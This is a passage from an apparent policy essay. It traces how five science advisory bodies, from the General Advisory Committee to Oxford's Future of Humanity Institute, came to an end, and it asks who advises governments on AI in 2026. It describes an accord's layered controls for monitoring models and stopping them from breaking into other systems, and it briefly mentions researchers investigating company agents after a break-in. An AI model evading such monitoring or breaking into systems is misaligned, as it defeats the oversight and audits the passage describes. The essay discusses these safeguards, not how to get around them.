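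The panel's other members answered that designers could divide the system into many units that worked almost independently, so that one error would not disable all of them. Parnas replied that the units would still have to share information to be effective, and that nobody could test them all together in a real battle either. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment partly supported the critics, warning of a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in battle.

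The government never built the system Reagan had described. The association contributed to the debate, but the cost, the unproven weapons and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain the outcome. The association did not advise an official who could dismiss it, so its later decline had different causes from the closure of the White House committee.

Once the fear of nuclear war had faded, the association worked on privacy, encryption and access to the internet. Newer groups soon specialised in these subjects, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which grew out of the association's Washington office in 1994. Membership fell, and the association dissolved in 2013. Some of its work had moved to organisations with paid staff. The main loss was a place where ordinary programmers could take a collective position on military software. No sizeable association of this kind existed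 when large language models arrived.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including threats to its survival. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and other fields. They advised governments and the public to take seriously dangers that most academics then considered too speculative, especially advanced AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the subject to a wide audience, and former staff went on to work at AI companies, in government and at other research institutes.

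The University of Oxford, not a government, closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, described a growing conflict between a fast-moving institute and a slow faculty. In the institute's final report, he wrote that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

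Some commentators pointed instead to Bostrom's apology in January 2023 for a racist email from the 1990s, and to the collapse shortly before of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which left the effective altruism movement, a close associate of the institute, without a major donor. These events may have made the faculty less willing to compromise, but they cannot explain restrictions that began in 2020. Most of the evidence comes from the institute's side because the faculty has not given a detailed public account. Sandberg accepted some of the blame, however, writing that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the university.

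The institute had money and willing donors but could not use either without the faculty's permission, a weakness that would not have shown in a list of its funders. Its AI governance group had already left Oxford and become an independent nonprofit in 2021, so much of the policy work continued. But the university lost a group that could work across disciplines for years without justifying each project to a single department.

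### Five endings and their causes

| Body | Founded by | Main cause | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Congress | Clash with policy | The committee, with less influence on the hydrogen bomb |
| President's Science Advisory Committee | President Truman | Clash with policy, after a loss of access | A White House science office, restored by law in 1976 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | Loss of patrons and a drive to cut spending | Its reports, and a later team at the Government Accountability Office |
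| Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility | Computer scientists | Loss of its defining issue and its members | The Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Future of Humanity Institute | A philosopher, within a university | The host's administrative power | Former staff and an independent AI governance group |

Withholding recommendations would not have saved all of these bodies. The Office of Technology Assessment avoided telling Congress what to do and was closed anyway. The General Advisory Committee condemned a weapon in moral terms and continued to exist because the law required it, though the law did not require Truman to follow its advice.

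### Who has the adviser's seat on AI?

The most prominent American agreement on AI in 2026 was between a president and company leaders. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chiefs of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page text with four layers of control:

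- technical controls that monitor what a model can do during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord has no legal force but says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method.

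Independent scientists could work as the auditors, but they would have much less standing than Oppenheimer's committee had. A company would choose them, and they would report to its board. In 1949 the commission passed its scientists' objections to Truman, so he had them when he made his decision. The published terms do not ensure that a president would see an auditor's objections to a new model.

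Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* that on October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. That experience is relevant to audits and disclosure, and the head of the force does not have to be a scientist. Lilienthal was also a lawyer, but the law required him to have a committee of scientists. The people Clayton consults may therefore matter more than his own training.

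In July 2026, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has a similar mixture of politicians and executives. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports 44 founding members. They include Amazon's Andy Jassy, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from several countries and the heads of UN agencies are also members.

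The commission plans to meet every year at the ITU's summit in Geneva and to work on trust in AI, access to it, and its use on social problems, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026). Axios doubts that such a varied group can agree on much about regulation, and thinks it may do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access. Executives can help with this because their companies can build networks and data centres. They have a clearer conflict of interest when the commission discusses, as part of its work on trust, how far governments should intervene in the industry.

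### Are executives replacing independent scientists?

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasted the commission "full of Big Tech executives" with the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which came out the same day. The contrast is fair as a description of the members, but the panel's job is to assess evidence, while the commission's is to find projects and commitments that its members can carry out. The commission has no authority over the panel's text and did not replace the panel at the governments' meeting in Geneva, where the scientists presented their findings. Overlapping membership is a more realistic concern. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce each have a senior employee on the panel and a representative on the commission, so they can comment on both the evidence and the response to it.

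The case that executives have replaced scientists as advisers is stronger in Washington. The Trump administration voted against the UN panel's members and then made its main safety agreement with the companies. Yet this does not prove that executives pushed out scientists who would otherwise have had influence. A president who distrusts regulation may choose advisers who share that view, much as Truman's officials found eminent physicists who wanted the hydrogen bomb. The executives also disagree with each other. The Brussels Times reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

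Scientists can also reach decision makers in other ways, as Garwin did when the White House would not publish his review. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists wrote *Converging Risks* for lawmakers, and two of the three main federal bills on AI would require evaluations by independent organisations. Congress can still hear from scientists outside the companies through briefings and reports of this kind, but these are weaker than a permanent office. Legislators can invite experts who already agree with them, and they have no staff like those of the Office of Technology Assessment to spend a year examining a disputed claim.

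Scientists who work for companies are still scientists, and Amodei trained as a physicist. Lawrence and Teller also had laboratories that stood to gain from a larger weapons programme. But Truman had a second group of scientists, who had full access to the secret data and no weapon of their own to promote. A government that relies on AI companies for both the data and its interpretation has no such group.

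Frontier developers have until the end of December 2026 to hire their outside auditors. METR and Redwood Research showed after the Hugging Face break-in that independent researchers can investigate a company's agents and publish what they find. If companies hire such groups and let them publish, scientists will have a role they lacked at the start of the year. But officials will still depend on executives to tell them what the auditors found if the reports go only to the companies' boards.
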